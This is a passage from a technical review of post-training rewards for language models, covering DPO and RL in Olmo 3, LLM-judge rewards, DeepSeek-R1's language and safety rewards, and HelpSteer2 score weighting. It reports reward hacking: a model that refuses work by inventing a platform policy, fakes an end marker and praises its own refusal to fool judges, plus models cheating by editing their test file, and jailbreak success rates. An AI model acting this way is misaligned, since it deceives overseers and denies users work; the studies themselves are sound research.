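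The quality gap between preferred and rejected answers mattered more than the quality of the preferred answers. Continuing SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered a 7B development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. For the Instruct model, the team did use a judge, but replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and using stronger models to write the answers did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. The team suspects that nearly all the answers were good, which left little contrast to learn from. It then included answers from weaker models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, and it found these steps critical.

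The next experiment tested DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) separately and together on the 7B Think model, with 1,000 steps of RL on the final mixture. The average covers ten tests. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

| Training | Average | IFEval | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
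| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 57.6 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 62.7 |
| SFT + RL | 71.9 | 82.8 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| SFT + DPO + RL | 74.1 | 82.3 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average and RL alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, close to the sum of 4.4, so the two gains are roughly additive on this measure. Results on individual tests are less consistent. RL lowered GPQA by 3.1 points after SFT but raised it by 1.6 after DPO, while it raised LiveCodeBench after SFT and lowered it after DPO. Each figure comes from one run. The gains in the average are well above the variation between OLMo 2's repeated SFT runs, but the pattern on any one test is less reliable.

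The team also reports that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after both had gone through RL, although the table shows it ahead on IFEval by half a point, which is well within chance. The model that started from DPO kept its advantage on tests that RL did not improve, such as AlpacaEval, but the two models ended with similar scores on tests that RL targeted directly. The Tülu 3 team had found much the same on GSM8K. An SFT model could reach the same verified reward as a DPO model, but it had to move further from its starting point, and the stronger starting model usually scored better on the test.

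### Short answers and the Instruct model

The Instruct model is also meant to give brief answers. Judges tend to prefer longer answers and larger models write longer ones, so the preferred answer in both kinds of preference data is usually longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data to counter this. They claim that preference tuning and reinforcement learning then work together, improving performance while the model keeps the brevity it learned. The table gives scores after SFT, DPO and RL, in that order. PopQA tests recall of facts.

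| Model | MATH | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | PopQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

Both stages improved MATH and IFBench at both sizes, which supports the first half of the claim for verifiable skills. But RL lowered chat scores on AlpacaEval by 2.4 points at 7B and by 9.9 at 32B, even though an LLM judge scored responses to 29% of the RL prompts. Factual recall also fell. The judge's reward may have prevented a larger loss, but it did not preserve all of DPO's gains.

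None of these scores measures length. Running the released DPO and RL models on the same prompts and counting tokens would test the claim about brevity. Chat prompts would be the most useful for this, because the judge is the only scorer in the mixture likely to favor longer answers.

### What happens when the judge is the whole reward

In Olmo 3 the judge scores a minority of the prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a judge scores every prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score prompts and answers from Tülu 3's preference data, in whole numbers from 0 to 9. On these scores they trained smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The small judges then supplied the reward for GRPO training of three models with 4 to 8 billion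 parameters, on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty. The gold-standard judge graded the results on 1,000 held-out prompts, so reward hacking would show up as the training judge's score rising while the gold-standard score fell.

Some of the small judges predicted a score directly. Others reasoned first, having learned to copy the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores. The two kinds performed similarly on fixed sets of answers. On a standard index of agreement, where 100 is perfect, the 14B direct judge reached 87.8 and the 8B reasoning judge 89.3.

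Direct and reasoning judges led to very different results in training. Almost every trained model eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from its own judge. With direct judges, the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, and every model was hacking its reward severely by the end. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose throughout, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then quickly.

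The high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with a 4B reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy. For example, when asked for a short essay on habits, the model refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a false marker for the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and invented a policy forbidding the request. The gold-standard judge rewarded this strategy even though its prompt already contained rules against such tricks and the team tried several times to strengthen them.

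The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and which compares pairs of answers in the widely used benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. Although the model refused to do the work, it won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing prompts and ranked above the much stronger Gemini 2.5. Its win rate was only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the models that started from Qwen did not match it.

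Three further experiments narrow down the cause. Training against reasoning judges that never saw the gold-standard judge's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, and the gold-standard score fell. Judges that reasoned in about 43 tokens instead of 982 also did worse. Giving the 14B direct judge a list of grading criteria for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, slightly above the 8B reasoning judge, but the models trained against it still hacked the reward. Agreement on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will hold up in training, because training keeps pushing the model toward answers on which the judge is wrong. One reading of the first experiment is that the judges that copied the gold-standard reasoning also copied its errors, so the models learned to fool both.

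### A learned score on the same answer that did work

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, report a less extreme case of training against a judge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write stories, rewarding it when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred its story to a human-written one, and tested the results with a different judge, GPT-5.5. The win rate rose, but the stories became less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. A stronger KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate.

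Their alternative adds a second network, a discriminator, that learns to tell the model's answers from human ones and keeps learning as the model changes. The reward is the task reward multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote the answer. The stories' win rate, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the judge-only run, and the stories were much more varied.

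The same method applies to tasks with a verified reward, and its results there contradict a simple reading of the Tülu 3 result. On bug fixing, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, matching training on the tests alone. Its fixes stayed as small as human ones, while training on the tests alone led the model to rewrite whole programs. On an arithmetic task that let the model edit its own test file, training on the flawed check alone produced cheating in over 96% of cases at every KL coefficient tried, compared with 1% with the discriminator. The demonstrations for that task came from another AI model, and a tenth of them contained cheating.

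Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. This made little difference on bug fixing. It worked worse on the arithmetic task because a cheating answer still earned the point for passing the check, even after the discriminator had learned to recognize it.

### Why the outcomes differ

Tülu 3 added a learned score to the verified reward on the same answers, which introduced noise, while Olmo 3 used the learned score on separate prompts and training was stable. Separate prompts have a clear advantage, since a chat score can no longer reward one correct mathematical solution over another. But the discriminator worked on the same answers as the verifier, so scoring the same answers with both signals cannot be the whole problem. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 experiments also differ in algorithm, reward scale, KL penalty and answer length. A fair test would keep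 the judge, the starting model and the mathematics prompts fixed, and change only whether the judge scores those prompts or separate chat prompts.

Olmo 3's stability probably didn't come from a better judge. Its judge was an off-the-shelf model with reasoning switched off. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the off-the-shelf 14B model from the same family, also with reasoning off, reached an agreement of only 41.7, and even direct judges trained to more than twice that led to severe hacking. Reference answers probably helped Olmo 3 more, because a fake policy refusal is harder to pass off when the judge has a proper answer to compare it with.

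The amount of training against the judge is a stronger candidate. The refusal trick began to spread quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps in which the judge scored every prompt. Olmo 3's comparison of starting points ran for 1,000 steps with about a fifth of the prompts judged, very roughly equivalent to 200 steps of judging every prompt. DeepSeek confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 steps, and NVIDIA gave them a short separate stage after the verified rewards. Both choices fit the same pattern. Batch sizes and models differ too much between these recipes to name a safe number of steps.

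A learned score may also be safer if it keeps updating during training. Tülu 3's value model and the discriminator both did, and both helped. The added reward model and the small judges stayed fixed, and the trained models ran into or exploited their errors. Four cases from three teams, chosen after the fact, are weak evidence for a rule, and Olmo 3's judge was also fixed. Running Olmo 3's mixture for several times as long, with people reading the chat answers at intervals, would show whether its verified prompts keep the model from exploiting the judge's errors or only delay this.

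## The language, format and safety rewards in DeepSeek-R1

Like Olmo 3, DeepSeek-R1 blends verified correctness with a learned score, but DeepSeek also rewarded properties of the reasoning text itself. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025, and a later revision added the reward formulas and appendices on reward hacking, the language reward and safety. The revision describes a much smaller experiment on single-language reasoning than the January version is commonly thought to report. A common reading of that version is that DeepSeek showed its full model losing accuracy when it had to reason in one language.

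### What each reward scores

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, with two rewards:

$$R_{\text{R1-Zero}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The reward for R1 has three terms:

$$R_{\text{R1}} = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}, \qquad R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

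The reasoning reward uses the same rules as R1-Zero, and the general reward is the helpfulness or safety score. The two rewards apply to different prompts, and each depends on a different part of the answer.

| Reward | Prompts | Text that determines it | How DeepSeek computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mathematics, code, science and logic | The final answer or program | Comparison with a reference answer, or tests for code |
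| Format | The same | The tags around the reasoning | A rule checks that the reasoning is inside them |
| Helpfulness | General requests | The final summary | A reward model trained on ranked answers |
| Safety | Risky requests | The reasoning and the summary | A second reward model |
| Language | All of the above | The reasoning | Share of words in the target language |

DeepSeek based the helpfulness score on the summary alone to limit interference with the reasoning. This works only in part, because GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer. When a summary scores well, the update also makes the reasoning before it more likely. The score doesn't depend on how helpful the chain of thought sounds, but it can still change the reasoning by reinforcing chains that end in highly rated summaries.

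R1-Zero's reasoning changed substantially during training, although no reward depended on its content and DeepSeek's prompt gave no advice on how to reason. The count of reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. A reader could have predicted from the reward formula that the model would adopt whatever raised accuracy, but not that it would use more reflective words or when this would happen.

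The format reward taught R1-Zero to follow one formatting rule, but the model got worse at following others. It scored 46.6 on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, down from 58.6 for the pretrained model. Its summaries also contained only the final answer, which helps explain why it won 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 87.6% for R1. The lack of explanation could be predicted from the reward, which had no term that encouraged it to explain its answers.

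### The other measures that kept R1 to one language

The language reward is the proportion of words in the target language, so it falls by 0.05 if 5% of the words in a chain of thought are in the wrong language. A correct answer adds 1, so removing that much mixing from every answer raises the average reward as much as a 5-point gain in accuracy. This equivalence holds only for the raw sum of the rewards, because training then divides by the group's standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt.

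The language reward can also rise without any improvement in the text, because it is a proportion. If a chain of thought has 1,000 words and 100 are in the wrong language, its reward is 0.90. Adding 1,000 words of filler in the right language would raise that to 0.95 without correcting any of the 100. The count also depends on how DeepSeek splits text into words, which is less obvious for Chinese because it is written without spaces.

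The reward was one of several measures DeepSeek took against language mixing. R1 first learned from a few thousand example answers built from R1-Zero's reasoning. DeepSeek discarded examples that mixed languages and had DeepSeek-V3 translate the remaining reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a language model imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results. After the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used the model to produce about 600,000 new reasoning examples and again removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. It then finetuned the pretrained model on these and about 200,000 examples on other topics before the last reinforcement learning stage.

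R1's consistency therefore cannot be credited to the language reward alone. R1 mostly reasons in one language, as the formula would suggest, but the examples might have been enough to produce the same result.

### What the language ablation tested

In the January version, DeepSeek wrote that the language reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" in ablation experiments. It gave no scores and did not identify the model, so readers would naturally assume it was R1. The revision identifies it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token. The revision reports no run of R1 without the language reward.

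DeepSeek trained the 7B model by reinforcement learning with and without the reward. Language consistency got steadily worse during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The two runs performed comparably on the mathematics benchmark, but the run with the reward did slightly worse on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek describes and plots these results but doesn't give the numerical scores.

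The experiment supports the claim that the reward prevented mixing in this model, since the two runs diverged during training. The claim about coding is weaker because a slight drop on one benchmark may be chance. Even identical runs of OLMo 2 differed slightly in their average scores, and single tests vary more than averages do. The drop may also be specific to a small model. According to the revision, the released model of the same name started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, which could make its coding skill more fragile than its math skill.

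The 7B model's starting point is also uncertain. DeepSeek writes that the model used the same initial examples as R1, which number in the thousands. But it describes the released model as finetuned on about 800,000 examples, and it had already filtered the reasoning portion of these for mixed languages. A model finetuned on the larger set would have less mixing to correct, so the reward's effect could depend on which starting point was used.

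The paper's comparison of R1 with R1-Zero, which had no language reward, doesn't isolate that reward's effect. R1 also differs from R1-Zero in its example answers, extra stages and preference rewards, and any of these could explain the gaps in either direction. R1-Zero scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75.8 against 71.5 on GPQA) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8), while R1 scored higher on AIME 2024 (79.8 against 77.9) and LiveCodeBench (65.9 against 50.0).

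DeepSeek also gives LiveCodeBench scores for three development models between R1-Zero and R1, which appear to match the first three stages of R1's pipeline. If so, the first reinforcement learning stage, which introduced the language reward, raised the score on medium problems from 73.3 to 81.8 and on hard ones from 23.2 to 30.4. The language reward may have made these gains smaller than they would otherwise have been, but only a run without it could measure that.

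### Why the preference rewards lasted 400 steps

DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Its evidence for this choice is a plot from a training run with the helpfulness reward model, in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases in the reward model, which gives high scores to some answers that people would not prefer.

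The plot does not show reward hacking in the strict sense, which would mean that the answers to general requests got worse, or at least no better, as their scores rose. Codeforces measures coding skill, which the helpfulness model does not score. A drop there fits the definition of over-optimization, but it could happen even if the helpfulness scores were perfectly accurate, because the general prompts could dominate the updates and the model could lose some of its coding skill. To tell this apart from reward hacking, people would have to rate the general answers at intervals during the run. In either case, DeepSeek needed to stop before the coding loss became serious.

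The final stage seems to have avoided that loss. If the development models match the stages as assumed above, LiveCodeBench scores rose from 81.4 to 83.5 on medium problems and from 33.2 to 34.4 on hard ones.

DeepSeek's summary table lists about 146,000 training prompts, of which 66,000, or about 45%, are general prompts. If the last 400 steps drew prompts in that proportion, they included as much training on preference rewards as about 180 steps on general prompts alone. The same calculation for Olmo 3 gave about 200. The two developers chose their limits independently and ended up with similar amounts of training against a learned score, but the figures are too rough to establish a rule.

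DeepSeek had earlier avoided learned rewards altogether for R1-Zero, citing the risk of reward hacking. It also tried a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps instead of the final answer. DeepSeek said it abandoned this approach because steps are hard to define, automatic labels for them are unreliable, and a learned step score "inevitably leads to reward hacking". For safety, where it had no rule to use instead, DeepSeek did accept a learned score that covers the reasoning.

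### Safety scores with and without the external filter

DeepSeek's own service adds a safety filter to the model. A keyword list flags possibly risky conversations, and DeepSeek-V3 then reviews each one against eleven written standards and decides whether to retract it. DeepSeek published scores with and without this filter for R1 and for V3, which has the same pretrained base. In the first three rows of the table, higher scores are safer. The other rows give shares of answers.

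| Measure | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | V3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, a test of harmful requests | 35.0 | 89.3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Average of six public safety tests | 85.9 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 96.3 |
| Safety score across 50 languages | 74.2 | 85.9 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Refusals of the same questions | 5.6% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
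| Unsafe answers with jailbreak prompts added | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| Refusals with jailbreak prompts added | 1.9% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

DeepSeek tested R1 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by attaching instructions from a set of 2,232 jailbreaks to its own test questions. R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it, but the filtered system refused 87.3% of the questions. The number 85.9 also appears twice with other meanings, neither of which is the share of unsafe answers.

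The six-test average may make the model without the filter look safer than it is. DeepSeek reports separate scores with and without the filter only for HarmBench, and the reported averages can be reproduced only if the other five scores are the same in both cases. The difference between the two averages, 85.9 and 95.0, therefore comes entirely from HarmBench. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to its tendency to fulfill requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics.

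These results don't show what the safety reward did. R1 received that reward and still gave more unsafe answers than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests, but V3 had its own post-training, and R1's long reasoning gives it more room to produce unsafe text. Without the safety reward, R1 might have been even less safe. DeepSeek reports no run that removes the reward. Comparing R1 with the last development model would at least isolate the final stage, but that model is not among DeepSeek's announced releases. The filtered scores are even less informative about training, since they mostly measure a separate system that anyone running the open-weight model would have to rebuild.

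In the January version, DeepSeek links one score to safety training. On a test of short factual questions in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7 and V3 scored 68.0. DeepSeek writes that R1 refused some questions after safety training and could have scored over 70 without it, but the paper includes no run to support this estimate. R1-Zero, which had no safety reward, scored 66.4, so refusals plausibly lowered R1's score, though perhaps by less than DeepSeek suggests.

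### Language rewards in later recipes

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, gives the exact value of every term in their reward. An answer in the wrong format gets 0 with no further grading. An answer in the right format gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if it is correct. The model gets another 0.1 if a classifier assigns the same language to the problem, the reasoning and the answer after formulas and code are removed. Answers close to the length limit lose up to 0.1.

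Mistral, like DeepSeek, saw its models mix languages, frequently combining English, Chinese and Russian words in early experiments without a language constraint. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added the language reward. It reports that the model then followed the user's language with little mixing, kept its performance on reasoning tasks, and could reason in languages beyond those six.

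*Magistral* includes no run without the language reward. The system prompt also tells the model to reason in the user's language, so the instruction, the translated problems and the reward may all have helped keep its reasoning in that language. The classifier gives one label to a whole text, and a few foreign words in a long chain of thought might not change that label. The reward was therefore a weak signal against occasional mixing, and the instruction and translated problems may have accounted for much of the effect.

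Mistral did test the model in several languages on translations of AIME 2024. It scored 73.6 in English, 69.3 in Spanish, 68.5 in French, 65.0 in Russian and 63.7 in Chinese, so it answered one to three fewer questions correctly in the other languages than in English. Mistral suggests that requiring the model to reason in the question's language may be responsible, but adds that the model it started from showed a similar drop. If so, most of the gap existed before the language reward, which may have lowered the non-English scores little or not at all.

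In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that such soft rewards constrain a model only weakly. Their M-Thinker models get a reward of −1 if the reasoning or the answer contains any language other than that of the question, or if the format is wrong. Otherwise, a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets between 1 and 2. An LLM judge sets the part above 1 by comparing the reasoning with the model's own English reasoning on the same problem.

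These designs reward language very differently. The table below gives the rewards for four answers to a non-English question. All four answers have the right format and none is too long. The DeepSeek-R1 column omits the format reward, which would add the same amount to every row.

| Answer | DeepSeek-R1 | Magistral | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning in the question's language | 2 | 1.1 | 1 to 2 |
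| Correct, reasoning entirely in English | 1 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Wrong, reasoning in the question's language | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, reasoning entirely in English | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |

Magistral's reward always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. M-Thinker's ranks a wrong answer in the right language above a correct answer with English reasoning. DeepSeek's scores these two equally when the reasoning switches language completely, but that is an extreme case, and typical mixing lowers the reward far less.

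Zhang and colleagues started from distilled versions of R1, including the 7B model that DeepSeek names in its ablation. The 1.5B version kept both its reasoning and its answer in the question's language for 91.0% of English problems and 63.0% of Chinese ones, but for only 10.9% of French ones, 0.7% of Japanese ones and 0.25% of Korean ones. Adding an instruction to use the question's language raised the average for the five languages they planned to train on from 6.0% to only 12.6%. These results are roughly what one would expect, because all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English. The language reward could train R1 to stay in one of those two languages, and R1's outputs gave the smaller models little training in any other.

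The M-Thinker models reached nearly 100% consistency and also answered more problems correctly. A strict language reward could still reduce accuracy on its own, because the recipe also included new example answers in each language and the judge's comparison with English reasoning, both meant to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also summarize other work from 2025 with less favorable results. Park and colleagues found that a few hundred GRPO updates were enough to amplify a model's existing preference for some languages, and that a language reward reduced this drift but caused a large drop in accuracy. Tam and colleagues found that models performed worse when they had to reason in the language of the question, especially when that language had little training data.

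These results are easier to reconcile if the performance loss from a language reward depends on how well the model already reasons in the required language. DeepSeek required Chinese or English, in which its models were strong, and found little or no loss. Mistral found moderate gaps in widely used languages. The large losses appeared in the studies that included weaker languages. The recipes differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but the pattern suggests that DeepSeek's ablation is a poor guide to how much performance a model would lose if a language reward required it to reason in Thai or Korean.

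### Readable reasoning and informative reasoning

DeepSeek says it made R1's reasoning readable mainly for product reasons, because users find natural, first-person reasoning more intuitive. Readable reasoning also lets a person check the steps behind an answer, but the benefit for oversight is limited because a bilingual reader or another language model can follow a chain of thought that mixes Chinese and English. The gain is mostly for users who read only one language, and for them it is large.

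Rewards for structure can reduce accuracy more than rewards for language. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes models trained to solve problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, so that others can audit the logic. A reward for correct results alone gave the highest accuracy, but the models reasoned in ordinary language and wrote only a minimal program at the end. With additional rewards for structure, up to 92.5% of programs had the required form, but accuracy fell to between 62% and 74%. The language reward requires much less of a model, since it can translate its steps without changing them.

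Whether a reward makes reasoning less informative depends largely on what it scores. The language term doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, so a model gains nothing from it by leaving out a step. The safety term does score the content of the reasoning. If the model considers a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuses, that reasoning may lower its score, and training could teach the model to leave it out while making the same decisions. Closed developers' rules on grading reasoning text address the same risk.

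R1's published scores suggest that this effect was limited. DeepSeek ran its safety tests both on R1's full output and on the answer with the reasoning hidden. Without the filter, R1 scored 35.0 on HarmBench with the reasoning included and 58.0 with it hidden, so in many cases the judge objected to the reasoning but not to the answer. The safety reward had not removed harmful content from the reasoning, which is bad for safety but means that the reasoning still revealed something the answer did not. Many of the failures involved copyrighted text, so the gap may mostly come from R1 recalling lyrics before deciding what to write.

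Leaving the reasoning unrewarded doesn't keep it informative either. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that GRPO with only an accuracy reward improved answers to multiple-choice questions about images and video, but made the reasoning agree with the final answer less often. The researchers then kept the model's reasoning, shuffled the answer options, and based the reward on whether the model still reached the same correct answer. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics, and agreement returned to at least its earlier level. In *CORA* (2026), a similar reward generally raised accuracy during training, more on visual puzzles than on spatial questions, which the paper attributes to the puzzles depending more on intermediate steps.

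These results weaken the idea that good reasoning text must lower accuracy. However, once a model has been trained to make its reasoning agree with its answer, a high agreement score is weaker evidence that the reasoning produced the answer. The model may have learned to write reasoning that fits an answer it would have given anyway. Shuffling the options makes this harder but does not rule it out.

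Much of what readers notice in R1's reasoning comes from training examples, not rewards. For some general requests, R1 learned from reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 wrote under instructions to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone and to begin with what the user really needs. Because DeepSeek's example reasoning is in the first person, R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or no first person. DeepSeek warns that this style mainly reflects the company's design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much. A passage in which R1 seems to consider a user's unstated needs is therefore weak evidence that doing so determined its answer.

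## How several scores become one number

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so developers who score several qualities have to combine the scores. DeepSeek added them with equal weights in R1's reward formula. NVIDIA combined them inside the reward model for its 2024 models and published the weights, so readers can calculate what the combined score favors.

### Five ratings and five weights

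*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes the data behind these reward models. About 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts, scoring each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is overall quality, correctness covers errors and omissions, and coherence covers clarity and consistency. Complexity is the level of education needed to understand the answer's language, and verbosity is how wordy the answer is relative to what the prompt asked for. NVIDIA then added a final layer to a pretrained language model and trained it to predict all five ratings.

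NVIDIA released versions with 340 and 70 billion parameters. For users who want one overall score, the model cards *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* and *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* recommend multiplying each rating by a weight and adding the results. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the human ratings, and the last two columns show each weight multiplied by that spread.

| Attribute | Spread | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight, 340B | Weight, 70B | Weight × spread, 340B | Weight × spread, 70B |
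|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.33 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

An attribute's effect on the total depends on how much its ratings vary as well as on its weight. In the 340B version, coherence has a larger weight than helpfulness, but most answers were coherent, so coherence ratings vary less and a typical difference in coherence moves the total less than a typical difference in helpfulness. Correctness has the largest effect in both versions, and it correlates so strongly with helpfulness that the two behave almost like one attribute. The last two columns are approximate because the model's predictions may vary less than the human ratings.

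Verbosity counts against an answer. The annotation guidelines include a yes-or-no prompt about whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 0 for complexity and verbosity, which adds up to 6.00 with the 340B weights. A full sentence with the same meaning gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2, for a total of 5.51. But complexity has a positive weight larger than the verbosity penalty, so if a longer answer gains one point on both, its score rises by 0.14.

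A weighted sum also lets good style make up for bad content. In another example from the guidelines, an answer that attributes eczema to a tainted body and soul gets 0 for correctness, 1 for helpfulness, 3 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, which gives a weighted total of 2.29. A useful list of treatments for the same prompt gets 5.52. The ranking is right, but nearly all of the bad answer's score comes from coherence and complexity. The guidelines also label it unsafe, but safety is not one of the five outputs.

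Wang and colleagues found the weights by search. They report that with those weights, the 340B version of the model was 92.0% accurate overall on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which a reward model should score the better answer higher. If the search also used RewardBench, that figure is somewhat inflated, just as checkpoint selection inflated some of Tülu 3's scores.

### What NVIDIA trained on

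NVIDIA's own training runs used a different blend. For PPO and for one round of DPO, Wang and colleagues scored answers as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, leaving out complexity and verbosity. They chose this blend because it best separated good from bad answers on RewardBench. Unlike the released weights, it did not push the model toward short answers.

Even without the penalty, the answers didn't get longer. They averaged 1,514 characters before PPO and 1,497 after it, although PPO ran for only 64 steps. More surprisingly, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563 even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format this test uses. If so, the large weight on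 correctness made the model more correct, if at all, only on the kinds of prompts where the reward model had scored its answers.

*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a training method that depends on the exact size of the merged score. DPO uses only which answer scored higher, so doubling every weight would change nothing. NVIDIA's variant, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), also uses the gap between the two scores. It trains the model until its implied preference for the higher-scoring answer matches $\sigma(\eta \times \text{gap})$, where $\eta$ is a scale that NVIDIA set to 1.

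With the recommended weights and the guideline ratings, the two answers about religious comments differ by 0.49, so the target preference is about 62%. The two eczema answers differ by 3.23, for a target of about 96%. DPO would keep pushing both preferences toward certainty. According to the report, this makes the model unlearn good answers that lost narrowly. Three rounds of RPO raised the IFEval score from 61.7 to 79.9, after DPO had left it almost unchanged. Those rounds also used a larger dataset with looser quality filtering, so using score gaps may explain only part of the gain.

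### One overall score instead of five

NVIDIA's main argument for five ratings is that a reward model that predicts verbosity as a separate rating can distinguish length from quality. Longer answers are often better, so a model trained only on which answer won may learn to reward length itself. NVIDIA's second argument is that developers can compare predicted ratings across prompts, because the ratings have a fixed meaning. A model trained on preferences learns only score differences within a prompt, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another.

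NVIDIA discarded synthetic conversations that scored below a threshold, which works only if scores are comparable across conversations. GRPO, however, is unaffected by a constant added to every answer's score, because it subtracts the average score for each prompt.

NVIDIA nevertheless moved to a single overall score. *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* introduces Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which was trained only on HelpSteer2 data, using both rating prediction and preferences. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, compared with 88.8% for the five-score model of the same size and 92.0% for the one almost five times larger. On reasoning, it scored 98.1%, against 90.7% for the smaller five-score model. The newer model also started from a later version of Llama, so the gain can't all be credited to the change in training method.

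Outsiders cannot see how much each quality counts toward a single score. With five outputs, a developer could set the verbosity weight to zero, or check whether a high score came from correctness or style. With one output, the relative importance of those qualities depends on the annotators' habits and the model's parameters, and developers can estimate it only by scoring many edited answers. The single-score model may also penalize wordiness less than the old weights did, because it learned overall quality from helpfulness ratings that were almost unrelated to verbosity, with a correlation of 0.06. NVIDIA's page for its hosted five-score model, *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, now marks the service as deprecated. The generative reward models in the Nemotron 3 family make the weighting even harder to see, since a language model that writes a judgment has no list of attribute weights to publish.

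### Why GRPO can cancel a weight

In HelpSteer2's weighted sum, one point of correctness adds the same amount to the reward on every prompt. This stayed true when NVIDIA used the sum in PPO, because it subtracted one fixed average and divided by one fixed standard deviation for all prompts. GRPO uses a different average and standard deviation for each prompt, and when there are several rewards, dividing by that standard deviation can make a reward's weight irrelevant.

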